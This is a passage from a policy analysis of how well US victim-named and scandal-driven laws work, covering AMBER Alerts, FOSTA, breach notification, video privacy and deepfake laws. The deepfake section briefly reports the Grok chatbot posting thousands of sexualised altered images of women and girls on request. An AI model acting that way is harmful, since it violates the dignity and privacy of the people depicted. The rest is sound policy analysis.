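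Congress threatened to withhold federal money from states that did not adopt the act, as it had with the earlier registry laws, but by 2021 only 17 states and three territories had fully adopted it. Some had objected that their own assessments were better, and on this evidence they were right. State resistance may have kept a bad law from spreading.

### AMBER Alerts

On 13 January 1996, a man in Arlington, Texas, dragged nine-year-old Amber Hagerman off her bicycle and drove away in a black truck. A witness saw the abduction, but the police had no quick way to ask the public to look for the truck. Her body was found in a creek four days later, and the murder remains unsolved. That autumn, after another Arlington mother suggested the idea, local broadcasters and police set up the first AMBER Alert system. A 2003 federal law brought many local plans into a coordinated national system.

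Of the laws in this section, the AMBER Alert law would have been most likely to help the person it commemorates. There was a witness and a description of the vehicle, and *AMBER Alert Program Turns 30* (Murray, 2026) reports that the autopsy showed Amber had been dead for only two days when she was found. An alert on the first evening might have saved her. How much alerts help other children depends partly on how many abductions resemble hers.

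Few AMBER Alerts involve abduction by a stranger. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's *2023 AMBER Alert Report* (2024) lists 185 alerts in 2023, of which 30 turned out to be hoaxes or mistakes. Of the remaining 155, the centre initially classed 91 as family abductions, and custody disputes or other domestic conflicts were the likely motive in 86. Nearly half of the identified abductors were the child's own parents. Eighteen abductors had no relation to the child, and ten of those were stealing a vehicle, apparently with the child inside. Murray puts the share of abductors who were strangers in 2024 at about 5%.

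Official recovery figures don't show how many children would have been recovered without an alert. The centre attributes 49 of the 183 recoveries in 2023 directly to an alert, and the Office of Justice Programs, the part of the US Justice Department that coordinates the system, counts 1,312 children recovered this way by the end of 2025. But a father who takes his daughter for a weekend in breach of a custody order, for example, may well bring her back on Monday even without an alert.

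Timothy Griffin, who helped to coin the term "crime control theater", has studied this problem for nearly two decades. His *Empirical Examination of AMBER Alert Successes* (2010) reviewed 333 publicised success stories and found that the alerts had rarely rescued a child from a clearly life-threatening situation. The system might have improved with experience and mobile phones, so *AMBER Alert Effectiveness Reexamined* (Griffin, Williams and Kadleck, 2022) used news reports to record what happened in 472 alerts from 2012 to 2015.

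Griffin and colleagues compared children who came home safe after an AMBER Alert contributed to their recovery with children who came home safe when the alert had played no part. If alerts were saving children from killers, the cases in which they helped should look more dangerous than the cases in which they didn't. The researchers found that the two groups were much alike on everything they could measure, which suggests that most of the children were at little risk to begin with. The abductor's relationship to the child did predict whether the child came home unharmed.

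Speed is part of the explanation. Griffin and colleagues note that most abducted children who are murdered are killed within hours. In 73 of the 122 cases from 2023 where both times are known, the alert went out more than three hours after someone reported the child missing. The police cannot simply send alerts faster, because they must first believe that a child has been abducted and is in serious danger, and that they have a useful description to broadcast.

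Griffin's claim to NBC Connecticut that there was "just no reason to believe the system is effective" goes a little too far. According to the same report, in 11 of the 49 successes in 2023 the abductor let the child go after hearing the alert, and about a quarter came from people spotting the vehicle. Some of those children may have been in danger, since parents can be dangerous too and news reports are a poor guide to what an abductor would have done next. It is fairer to conclude that alerts help get some children back sooner, mostly from relatives, and that there is little evidence they prevent murders like Amber's. Getting children back sooner matters, especially to the other parent, but it isn't why the system exists or how officials usually describe it.

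### The Brady Act

The Brady Act's one measured benefit went to people who have little in common with the man it is named after. John Hinckley shot James Brady, President Reagan's press secretary, in 1981 while trying to kill the president. The act, which took effect in 1994, required licensed gun dealers across the country to start a background check on each handgun buyer and wait before handing over the gun.

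Fanarraga summarises a 2000 evaluation of the Brady Act by the economists Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook. They used national death records from 1985 to 1997 and adjusted for differences in age, race, income, poverty, alcohol consumption and urban residence. Death records avoid most of the reporting problem that affects much research on sex offences. The act was not associated with a fall in homicides or in suicides overall, but it was associated with fewer gun suicides among people aged 55 and over.

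The waiting period is a plausible explanation. Someone who wants a gun during a suicidal crisis may feel differently a few days later, while someone planning a murder can wait, or buy from an unlicensed seller, who has no duty to run a background check. But this age group was one of several comparisons, and when many are tested, one is fairly likely to show an effect by chance. The overall suicide rate also did not fall, so some people may have used other methods.

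The lack of an effect on homicide is more informative than the lack of an effect in the New Jersey study, because there are far more homicides nationwide than the 49 arrests in that study. But the study covers only the law's first four years, so any effect that built up slowly, as fewer guns reached people who should not have them, would have been hard to detect by 1997.

The act looks mixed on the four tests set out earlier. It covers the type of weapon Hinckley used but leaves out sellers who are not dealers. The harm it most clearly reduced was not the one Congress meant to reduce, so a researcher who looked only at shootings of other people would have judged it a failure.

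### Do money, staff and standards explain the results?

These four laws don't fit well with critics' expectation that symbolic laws will fail for lack of money and staff. Money may be necessary for a law to work, but here it did not make up for weak design. New Jersey created a special unit in each county prosecutor's office and spent millions, with no clear reduction in sexual reoffending. AMBER Alerts have 81 separate plans, a national coordinator and a call centre, but they seldom seem to rescue children from murderers. The Adam Walsh Act threatened states with the loss of federal money, but its tiers were badly designed, and better funding would only have paid for more people to apply them.

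The results seem to depend more on what people are expected to do with the information a law gives them. A police officer who knows that a convicted offender lives on a certain street can visit him, or question him first when someone nearby reports an assault. A gun dealer has one specific task before a sale, but a parent who receives a leaflet about a neighbour has no such task. Zgoba and colleagues quote an earlier study of notification: "Exactly what action is expected is not clear". Surveys show that parents who receive such warnings take more care to protect their families. But most abusers are family members or people the family knows, and many have no record, so extra caution towards a stranger down the road achieves little.

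This explanation is partly a guess. The best evidence for it is the contrast between registration and notification, because Prescott and Rockoff compared the two policies in the same states with the same data. The Brady Act fits it only loosely, because the dealers' duties did not reduce homicides. All four laws also deal with violent crime, sexual abuse or kidnapping, and many victim-named laws deal with other subjects.

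The Danny Keysar act relies on safety standards for cribs and other nursery products rather than on punishment after the fact. A crib that can't collapse protects a baby even if the parents have never heard of the danger, and nobody has to predict which manufacturer or parent is a risk. In principle, this gives the act an advantage over Megan's Law. To judge its results, researchers would need to compare how many children died in such products before and after the standards took effect, and to know how many old cribs stayed in use. The manufacturer had already recalled the crib that killed Danny Keysar, so a standard for new products would not by itself have saved him.

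## Outcome studies of technology laws passed after scandals

Like Megan's Law, data breach notification laws warn people about a danger, but the people they warn have something definite to do. Customers who learn that criminals have their Social Security numbers can ask the credit agencies to freeze their files, so that nobody can open an account in their names. States adopted these laws at different times, so researchers can use difference-in-differences to estimate their effects. The federal laws that followed scandals over sex trafficking websites, online prescriptions and video rentals don't allow such a comparison, and the evidence on them is weaker.

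### Data breach notification

California passed the first data breach notification law in 2002, after hackers broke into the state's payroll database. Few people elsewhere noticed until February 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had bought personal records on well over 100,000 people. ChoicePoint at first notified only Californians, because only California required it to. It notified the other victims after officials in other states protested. Other legislatures then passed their own versions of the law, ending with South Dakota and Alabama in 2018.

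The ChoicePoint scandal was closer to the sale of Amy Boyer's details than to a hack, because the company sold records to people who should never have had them. A notification law requires a company to disclose what happened afterwards but does not forbid careless selling. Lawmakers hope that customers will then protect themselves and that companies will take more care to avoid the embarrassment. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) treats companies' fear for their reputation and sales as the main way these laws are supposed to work.

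In the best-known test, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) applied difference-in-differences to identity theft reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, received from 2002 to 2009. They found that disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

The 6.1% reduction applies only to identity thefts caused by breaches, which made up an estimated 35% of known identity thefts at most. A reduction of that size would therefore prevent at most about 21 of every 1,000 known thefts, or 2%. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2008) found no statistically significant effect in an earlier draft of the same study, even after they allowed for income, urbanisation, the strictness of the law and trade between states. The published version had more years of data, which is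 a good reason for a result to change, but an effect that appears only in the longer series is probably not large.

The true effect may be bigger than the estimate, because breach letters prompt people to check their accounts and report what they find, and because the ChoicePoint letters also went to people in the comparison states.

The legal scholar Aniket Kesari has since studied why some of these laws might work better than others, in an article whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*. Kesari also used FTC reports, going back to 2000, but applied synthetic control, which compares each state that adopted a law with a weighted mix of other states chosen to match its record before the law. The basic duty to tell customers had only a small effect, and so did letting customers sue. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator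 as well cut reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that made companies send letters even about low-risk breaches raised reports by 4%.

The 4% rise is hard to interpret, because people who get more letters may ignore them all or may simply report more. The 10% fall is more useful because it suggests that disclosure does more when the recipient is an official who can investigate the company. Prescott and Rockoff similarly found that telling the police about sex offenders worked better than telling the public. The fall also means that most of the good came from a part of the law that only some states adopted. *Sound and Fury* still calls the effectiveness of these laws "far from settled", which is fair, though the disagreement is now mostly over whether the effect is small or zero.

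### FOSTA

By 2018 the classified advertising website Backpage dominated the American market for online sex advertisements. Women whom traffickers had sold there as children sued the site and lost, because Section 230, part of a 1996 law, protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. In January 2017 Senate investigators reported that Backpage had been editing advertisements to remove words suggesting that the person for sale was a child. The following year Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA.

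The act made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person. The maximum sentence rises to 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards the fact that the site contributes to sex trafficking. People harmed by these aggravated offences can sue. The act also removed some of the protection that Section 230 gave websites against trafficking cases.

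Congress wanted to stop trafficking, which means forcing or deceiving adults into selling sex or involving children in it, but for a practical reason it wrote a crime that covers prostitution in general. Justice Department officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that advertisements rarely if ever reveal trafficking. Prosecutors can more easily prove that a site's owner meant to sell advertisements for prostitution. But a crime defined that way also threatens sites used by adults who sell sex by choice.

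Prosecutors already had tools to go after websites like Backpage before FOSTA. They seized Backpage on 6 April 2018, five days before FOSTA became law, and charged seven of the people behind it with racketeering and money laundering. Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) reports that supporters had said the law would give police and prosecutors the tools to go after such websites.

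GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report that FOSTA required, counted at least 11 federal cases from 2014 to 2020 against people who controlled online platforms for commercial sex. By March 2021, prosecutors had charged the aggravated FOSTA offence in only one of them, against Wilhan Martono, the owner of CityXGuide. They had charged the basic offence in a 2019 case, but the judge acquitted the defendant on that count. In 2020, two years after FOSTA passed, they charged two people who ran vipescorts.com with money laundering offences instead. One person had sued under the act by then, for $26 million, and the court dismissed the case.

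Officials explained to GAO that the law was new and could not apply to earlier conduct, and that the older charges were working well. In Filter's *Federal Watchdog*, a GAO director said it might be premature to call the law useless after three years, but confirmed that it had not led to many prosecutions. In the CityXGuide case, however, Wilhan Martono pleaded guilty in August 2021 to the FOSTA offence and to conspiracy (Department of Justice's *US v. Wilhan Martono (CityXGuide)*). He was sentenced to more than eight years in prison and forfeiture of over $15 million (U.S. Attorney's Office's *CityXGuide Owner Sentenced to 8+ Years in Prison* (2022)).

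One aggravated case in three years is weaker evidence against the law than critics suggest, because there are few potential defendants. GAO used only 27 platforms to illustrate the market in 2020, and it found fewer than two federal cases a year under all laws together. The count also leaves out any lawsuits that the change to Section 230 made possible under older trafficking law. A better criticism is that the new crime seldom let prosecutors do anything they could not do before. Its main advantage is a longer maximum sentence, since the older charges usually have maximums of 5, 10 or 20 years.

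The market changed more than one would expect from the number of prosecutions. Many operators moved their servers and domain names abroad, mostly to Europe, and no site replaced Backpage as the national leader. Sellers shifted to social media, dating apps and "hobby boards", where buyers review the people they have paid for sex. In 2019 the FBI wrote that its ability to find victims and traffickers had fallen significantly since Backpage closed. Agents had known the site well, and the company generally answered legal requests for information, whereas getting evidence from a foreign company can take months or years.

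GAO concluded that FOSTA's effects cannot be separated from those of the Backpage seizure in the same week, though critics often blame the law for all of them. The FBI's complaint is about the seizure, which would have happened without FOSTA. Similarly, when Craigslist removed its "adult" section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, the trade moved to Backpage. One change was due to FOSTA alone, because Craigslist closed its personal advertisements, most of them ordinary dating notices, about two weeks before the seizure and gave the new law as its reason. That is good evidence of overbreadth, since a company dropped a lawful service for fear of what a few users might do with it.

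The evidence on harm to sex workers has the same problem of timing. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* reports that studies suggest the law probably put them at greater risk, because they lost sites where they advertised and communicated and had to work on the street. In a 2020 online survey of 98 sex workers by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf, about 72% said that their finances had become less stable. Such surveys reach people whom activists can contact, who may differ from other sex workers, and they ask about changes that followed both events. Still, the explanation is plausible, and respondents are unlikely to be mistaken about losing income, though it is much less clear how much violence increased.

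A defender could reply that the goal was to drive these sites out of the country, and that even a badly run market abroad is smaller and harder to use than Backpage was. That may be right, but nobody has shown that fewer people were trafficked. Federal trafficking prosecutions don't help settle the question, because they had been falling since 2015, before either event.

Judges have reduced the risk that the offence covers ordinary speech. The court in Martono's case ruled that FOSTA was neither too vague nor overbroad, and in 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the offence, reading it narrowly to cover people who help with acts of prostitution rather than those who advocate for sex workers. That ruling came five years after Craigslist closed its personals. Brookings also notes that Congress showed little interest in the GAO report, so it did not use the evidence from a review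 that the law itself required.

### The Ryan Haight Act

The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 requires a doctor to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet. A website that sold pills based on an online questionnaire could hardly arrange thousands of these examinations.

The drafters foresaw that honest doctors might treat patients remotely, and the act exempts seven kinds of telemedicine from the rule. One exemption is for doctors who hold a special registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), but doctors could not use it because the DEA had not created the registration. In 2018 Congress gave the DEA a year to do so, and the agency missed the deadline.

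Covid-19 then made the gap obvious. In March 2020 the DEA let doctors prescribe controlled drugs after a remote consultation alone, and it extended the waiver four times, the fourth time until the end of 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *DEA issues 4th extension of telehealth controlled substance flexibilities* describes the agency's fears about letting the waiver lapse. When Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, stopped covering many remote appointments for 41 days in late 2025, their use fell by 40% in some states. In *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026), a Las Vegas psychiatrist describes a patient in rural Nevada who might have to drive six hours to keep getting treatment.

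The DEA published its final rule in December 2026, eighteen years after the act. *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) creates two registrations, which take effect on 1 January 2027. The basic one covers drugs in the less tightly controlled Schedules III to V, such as Xanax. The other also covers Schedule II drugs, such as Adderall, and is open only to specialists such as psychiatrists, cancer doctors and hospice physicians. Vicodin was in Schedule III when Haight took it, but the DEA moved it to Schedule II in 2014, so most family doctors will still have to see a patient in person before prescribing it. The older waiver continues until 15 August 2027 to give doctors time to apply.

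The DEA changed its plans in response to 6,475 comments. It had wanted doctors to check prescription records in every state, to catch patients who collect the same drug from several doctors, but it accepted that this was impracticable. Doctors will instead check records in the patient's state, their own, states that share records with either, and any other state where they have reason to think the patient might fill the prescription. The DEA also dropped a proposed registration for online platforms, so the new duties fall on doctors and pharmacies. Some reporting will not start until 2032. *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that telehealth lobbyists still think parts of the rule could restrict access to drugs.

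It is unknown whether the in-person rule prevented overdoses. The rule took effect nationwide at once and was suspended in the same month that pandemic lockdowns began, so neither change allows a clean comparison. The original danger remained during the suspension. The Justice Department prosecuted the founder of Done, a telehealth company, over what it called a $100 million scheme to supply Adderall to people who should not have had it. It could do so while the in-person rule was suspended because doctors must still have a legitimate medical purpose for any prescription. This is some evidence that the rule made prosecution easier but wasn't necessary for it, though one case isn't enough to tell how many smaller abuses went unprosecuted.

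### The Video Privacy Protection Act

In 1987 President Reagan nominated the judge Robert Bork to the Supreme Court. A video store clerk gave a reporter for the Washington City Paper a list of 146 films that Bork had rented, and the newspaper published an article about these innocuous rentals. *Does a video store privacy law apply online?* (Mark, 2026) mentions James Bond and Alfred Hitchcock, and says that the article had no part in the Senate's rejection of Bork. Members of Congress were still alarmed, and in 1988 they passed the Video Privacy Protection Act, which lets customers sue a video business that reveals what they watched.

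The Video Privacy Protection Act looks like a very narrow response to a scandal. Nobody had shown that video clerks often leaked rental lists, and the act did not cover the records of bookshops, pharmacies or nearly any other business. But its definitions covered more than the video rentals involved in the scandal. A "video tape service provider" includes businesses that deliver "similar audio visual materials", and a "consumer" is anyone who rents, buys or subscribes to "goods or services" from such a provider. This wording kept the act applicable after video shops disappeared.

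In 2022 Michael Salazar signed up for an email newsletter from 247Sports, a college sports site owned by Paramount, and watched videos there. The site contained a Facebook tracking pixel, a piece of code that, according to Salazar's lawsuit, sent Facebook a record of the videos he watched. Many companies use such pixels to target advertising. The Video Privacy Protection Act sets damages at $2,500, and Knisely writes in *US Supreme Court to decide who qualifies as a consumer* that this sum has led to many class actions, in which one customer sues on behalf of many. A site with a million subscribers could in theory owe $2.5 billion.

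The Supreme Court had never interpreted the act before it agreed to hear Salazar's case in January 2026. Salazar subscribed to a newsletter, so the issue is whether "goods or services" means everything a video provider offers or only its videos. Appeals courts had split two to two on the question, and the one that ruled against Salazar had chosen the narrower reading.

The justices heard the case on 14 October 2026 and had not ruled by early December. Kunzelman (2026), in *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*, reports that Justice Elena Kagan found the wording "relatively clear" and told Paramount that companies could ask customers for consent. Justice Samuel Alito wondered why so many trial judges had rejected a literal reading. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, thought the Court would probably side with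 Salazar but might limit similar lawsuits, while Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* emphasised several justices' worry about a flood of litigation.

Paramount argues that Salazar wants to turn a law on video shops into a ban on targeted advertising. RILA's *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2026), a brief to the Court on behalf of retailers, similarly objects to suits over routine videos that help customers shop. The retailers have a point about proportion, because a shop that posts a clip of someone assembling a bookcase could face damages for sharing who watched it that it would not face for sharing the same customer's purchases, and no legislator planned that difference. But the harm in Salazar's case is much the same as in Bork's, since a business passed on, without permission, a record of what someone watched. If anything, the newer practice is a better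 target, because pixels reveal the habits of far more people than a video shop clerk could.

EPIC's *SCOTUS to Hear Case Over Proper Scope of the Video Privacy Protection* (2026) explains that advocates rely on the Video Privacy Protection Act because the United States has no general federal privacy law. Nobody seems to have measured whether the act reduced disclosures. But the lawsuits under it show that a law can be enforced for decades without an enforcement budget if ordinary people can sue for a fixed sum. Amy Boyer's Law would have given people a similar right, so it might have affected data brokers more than its lack of enforcement money suggests.

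### How the four laws aged

The wording of a law matters less than one might expect to how well it works as technology changes. The Video Privacy Protection Act refers to video tapes but still applies to websites. FOSTA uses the term "interactive computer service", which is broad enough to cover almost any online business. Its difficulties come from operators who moved to where American police cannot easily reach them, and better definitions would not have helped with that.

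It mattered more whether somebody could revise the rules and had a reason to. State legislatures could revise their breach laws one at a time. California later extended its law to stolen passwords for online accounts, which hardly mattered in 2002. Because the states' laws differed, Kesari could also find out which provisions worked. Congress revised the video act once, in 2012, to suit streaming services such as Netflix, and left the harder question of tracking to the courts. The Ryan Haight Act looked the most adaptable on paper because it let the DEA make exceptions, but the agency could leave the registration unwritten for years with little consequence to itself, while patients and doctors bore the inconvenience. It finished only when the repeated extensions had themselves become embarrassing.

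This suggests that the usual advice to write "technology-neutral" laws is incomplete. A deadline with an automatic default might have helped the Haight Act more than neutral wording. For example, Congress could have let doctors prescribe by video under default conditions unless the DEA issued different ones within two years, so that patients' access did not depend on the agency acting.

Federal laws on newer harms, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove sexual images shared without consent, will be as hard to evaluate as FOSTA because they also apply everywhere at once. Congress could make evaluation easier by applying the requirements to different groups of companies at different times and funding a count of the harm before the first group starts. It did neither for FOSTA, so GAO could only compare the online commercial sex market before and after a week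 in which the government seized Backpage and FOSTA became law.

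## US deepfake laws: what they cover and how often they are used

When Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in April 2025, most states already had a law on sexual deepfakes, and the oldest of those laws were about six years old. These laws differ in whom they hold responsible, and most deal with only one of the parties involved. A fake nude usually involves a person who asks for it, a company whose software generates it, a website that shows it, and other businesses that advertise the software or process the payments.

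### The cases behind the laws

In December 2017, Reddit users made dozens of fake nude photos of famous women with face-swapping software, as Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian recount in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Two months later Reddit banned their forum, which had over 90,000 subscribers, and many subscribers moved to a site called MrDeepFakes. The first state deepfake laws followed in 2019.

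Early deepfake software took skill to use, but by 2023 anyone could upload a photo to a "nudify" app and get a fake nude within minutes. That October, reports emerged that high school pupils were doing this to classmates. The victims included two 14-year-olds, Elliston Berry in Texas and Francesca Mani in New Jersey, and Mani campaigned for new laws. Fakes of Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024 brought the subject much more publicity.

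According to Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims*, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in response to the school cases, after victims and their families testified to Congress. Senator Cory Booker briefly held up the bill, objecting to its vague wording and to criminal penalties that might reach too far. He gave way under strong public pressure, and the Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent. This looks like the reputational cascade that Kuran and Sunstein describe, although Booker's objections may also have been resolved.

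The act is scandal-driven but not victim-named. Its name is an acronym of its official title, which is about tools to stop exploitation through deepfakes online. In Sheppard's experiment, people remembered such acronyms better than victims' names.

The next scandal began in late December 2025, when the act was already law. Users of the social network X began replying to photos of women and girls by asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to "put a bikini on her". Grok posted more than 6,700 altered pictures an hour in the replies. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying subscribers, but journalists found that other users could still make such pictures on Grok's own website and app. Later that month California's attorney general sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop.

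### How states have written their laws

Most state laws punish the individual who shares the image. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Virginia did this in 2019 by adding fakes to its existing law on "revenge porn", meaning real intimate images that someone, often a former partner, publishes without consent. Extending an old law is quick, and every state had one to extend. Louk (2026), in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, counts at least 45 states whose laws now cover fakes. But older laws can contain assumptions that no longer fit. Louk notes that when Congress wrote an earlier federal law on intimate images, it expected the victim and offender to know each other.

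Other laws, including one Texas passed in 2025, make it a crime to create the image. These laws let the police act before an image spreads, but people usually make these images in private, so the police may never learn of them. Ding and colleagues add that several states do not clearly define the creator. It could be the user who typed the request, the app that passed it on or the company whose model generated the image.

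California and Illinois let victims sue. California's 2019 law allows up to $150,000 in statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of financial loss. But the victim first has to find out who made or posted the image, and Louk says they usually hide behind throwaway accounts or software that disguises their location. The culprit may also be a teenager with no money to pay damages.

A removal duty helps the victim even if nobody identifies the culprit. California requires social media platforms to give users an accessible way to report fake sexual images of themselves. New York lets victims ask a court to order a website to take an image down permanently. A removal duty cannot prevent the first few hours of circulation, which may do the most harm in a school.

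A few states regulate the makers of deepfake tools. Tennessee makes it a crime to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software designed for making the prohibited material. In Arkansas, the attorney general can sue the provider or developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the company lacked reasonable safeguards. Ding and colleagues point out that the two laws cover different products. An app built for undressing people that nobody has used yet could break Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's. The reverse seems true of a general image generator that people misuse, because it wasn't designed for that purpose. Minnesota banned nudification services in May 2026, and xAI has sued to block the ban.

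*Criminalizing Deepfakes* (Fichtner and Strader, 2026) reviews all state deepfake laws passed between January 2018 and 19 May 2025, the day the president signed the federal act. It finds 89 laws in 41 states and groups them by what they prohibit: child sexual abuse material, sexual deepfakes made without consent, election deepfakes, and newer uses such as fraud and commercial impersonation. The laws vary significantly in definitions and scope. The paper recommends consistent definitions, wider protection and more capacity to enforce the laws.

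More capacity is the safest of these recommendations. Consistent definitions would help victims whose images cross state lines, as nearly all online images do, but a bad definition could then spread to every state. Uniform laws could also make it harder to learn which provisions work. Kesari could identify which data breach provisions reduced identity theft only because they differed between states.

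### The technologies that the laws leave out

To find out which parts of the deepfake business the law reaches, Ding and colleagues listed 11 technologies that help people make or spread fake sexual images. They drew on over a hundred sources, including academic papers, news investigations and platforms' terms of service. Three of the technologies help create the images: training datasets, AI models, and the apps and websites people use to run the models. Distribution channels, such as social networks, display the images. Four help people find the images or the tools: online communities that give technical advice, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores. Two provide infrastructure, namely the sites where developers share models and the companies that supply hosting, domain names and log-in services. The last is payment processing.

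They then read the federal act and 63 state laws from 44 states, using a tracker that the advocacy group Public Citizen maintains. They included only enacted laws that protect everyone, not just minors. For each law, they asked whether the text explicitly targets a technology company or product and, if so, which of the 11 technologies it most likely covers.

Only five of the 63 state laws (7.9%) covered the technologies used to create or distribute deepfake images. Nearly all the others target individuals who create, solicit or share the images. The federal act and the California and New York laws cover distribution channels, while the Tennessee, Arkansas and Texas laws cover the models and apps that create the images. Minnesota's ban, which passed on the day the researchers last consulted the tracker, covers apps and websites but not the underlying models. By this reading, American deepfake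 laws cover three of the 11 technologies.

The count of five is approximate. The Texas law creates a crime for individuals and mentions the providers and developers of AI software in an exemption, so it regulates them indirectly at best. Louk reports that California amended its civil law in 2025 to cover nudification websites explicitly, but the mapping lists only the state's reporting duty for platforms. General laws can also apply to companies that no deepfake law mentions. California's attorney general cited both civil and criminal law in the letter to xAI. Even after correcting for these cases, the count would still be only a handful of the 63 laws.

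The gaps matter to the extent that businesses the laws don't cover contribute to the harm, and some seem to contribute a lot. In an audit of 85 nudify websites, Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, and 53 let users log in with a Google account. MrDeepFakes, which had over 650,000 users, closed for good in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. A 2026 report by the Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photos, with 705 million downloads in total. Many of those downloads were probably by people who wanted an ordinary photo editor, so the total is a poor measure of how many people made fake nudes. Google and Apple removed dozens of the apps after the press reported on them.

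No deepfake law required these businesses to act, which could mean that such a law is unnecessary. But they often acted only when journalists or public officials were watching, and the results did not always last. *As Deepfake Bans Take Effect, Child Offenders Remain a Stumbling Block* (Mithani, 2025) reports that in spring 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people after payment companies refused to work with it. Users then copied more than 5,000 of the models to another site, Hugging Face.

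A legislature that tried to close all eight gaps would face the same problem as FOSTA. Cloudflare and Google's log-in service support a large share of the ordinary web, and a company that faces liability for a few bad customers may drop many harmless ones, as Craigslist did with its dating advertisements. Requiring companies to cut off a nudify service only after a court or regulator has identified it would reduce this risk, but the process would be slow and new services would keep appearing.

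### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The federal act creates criminal offences for individuals and a removal duty for platforms. The offences have applied since President Trump signed the act on 19 May 2025. They cover publishing real or fake intimate images and threatening to do so. Making a fake and keeping it private is not an offence under the act.

The US Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* lists the conditions for an offence involving a fake of an adult. The person must be identifiable and must not have consented, the picture must not be a matter of public concern, and the poster must have either meant to cause harm or caused it. For a victim under 18, the offence depends on intent to abuse, humiliate, harass, degrade or sexually gratify, according to Versus Texas' *Take It Down Act*, a law firm's guide. The maximum sentence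 is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor.

These conditions make the offence fairly narrow, perhaps too narrow to cover some of the Grok pictures. It concerns sexually explicit images, so a fake of a woman in a bikini probably does not count, however humiliating it is. For the explicit pictures, prosecutors would still have to decide who published them, because a user requested them and Grok posted them.

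The removal duty began a year later, on 19 May 2026. National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) explains that it applies to websites, services and apps that mainly provide a forum for user content. They must give people a way to request the removal of intimate images, real or fake, posted without their consent. After a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is still unclear.

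Only the FTC can enforce the removal duty, and it can seek up to $53,088 for each violation. Victims cannot sue platforms under the act, unlike customers under the Video Privacy Protection Act, which stayed in use for decades because they could bring their own cases. Most commentators think Section 230, the 1996 law that protected Backpage, does not protect platforms from the FTC here, because Congress put the new provisions in a part of the communications statutes that Section 230 exempts. Louk adds that a platform might still use Section 230 to defeat a victim's lawsuit over an ignored request.

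### The objection about false notices

Before the act passed, civil liberties groups warned that people would use its removal process to censor lawful material. Someone could report a newsworthy photo, or an adult performer's own work, as an intimate image published without consent. The platform would have two days to check whether the report was true, often with no way of knowing who is in the picture or what they agreed to.

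The act's penalties all encourage removal. Louk explains that a platform that removes an image in good faith is safe from liability even if the report was wrong, but a platform that refuses a request has no such protection. If a platform thinks there is only a 1% chance that the FTC would fine it for leaving a post up, its expected loss is 1% of $53,088, or about $530, and hardly any single post earns that much. A platform that cared only about money would remove the post without looking at it.

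Defenders of the act can reply that leaving a fake nude online does more harm than wrongly removing a lawful picture, because a platform can restore the picture but nobody can recall a fake nude that a whole school has already saved. The duty also covers only intimate images, so platforms should be able to quickly reject an attempt to use it against a critical article or an ordinary political post. The fine is a maximum, and the FTC would have to pursue it, so refusing a doubtful request is less risky than the sum suggests.

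The reply is convincing for most posts but not for those of adult performers, whose lawful work looks exactly like the images the act targets. Few of them can afford to lose income while a platform reconsiders. Congress could easily improve the act by giving platforms that investigate a report and refuse it in good faith the same protection as those that remove the image. This would not require a longer deadline for clear cases.

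The FTC is not set up to measure how often platforms remove lawful material. Its complaint website takes reports of platforms that ignored a valid removal request or have no process for receiving one (FTC, 2026). It does not invite reports from people whose lawful posts were removed, so any complaint figures the agency publishes will leave out these mistaken removals.

### Federal prosecutions and seizures

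James Strahler, an Ohio man who harassed at least six women, some of them former girlfriends, was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. He sent the women and their relatives AI-made sexual images, and threatened to send the images to friends and family unless the women supplied real ones. Local police arrested him in January 2025 and charged him with misdemeanours, but the harassment continued after his release. Ohio had no law specifically on deepfakes (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The police eventually passed the case to the FBI. In April 2026 Strahler pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries, the offence the act created.

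A judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in September 2026. The new offence carries a maximum of two or three years, so it can account for only a small part of the sentence. The case is stronger evidence of the need for federal investigators than of the need for the new offence. Prosecutors can also bring a case over AI-made nudes without the new offence, as the US Department of Justice's *New York man faces federal cyberstalking charge* illustrates. A count of charges under the act therefore misses some federal deepfake cases.

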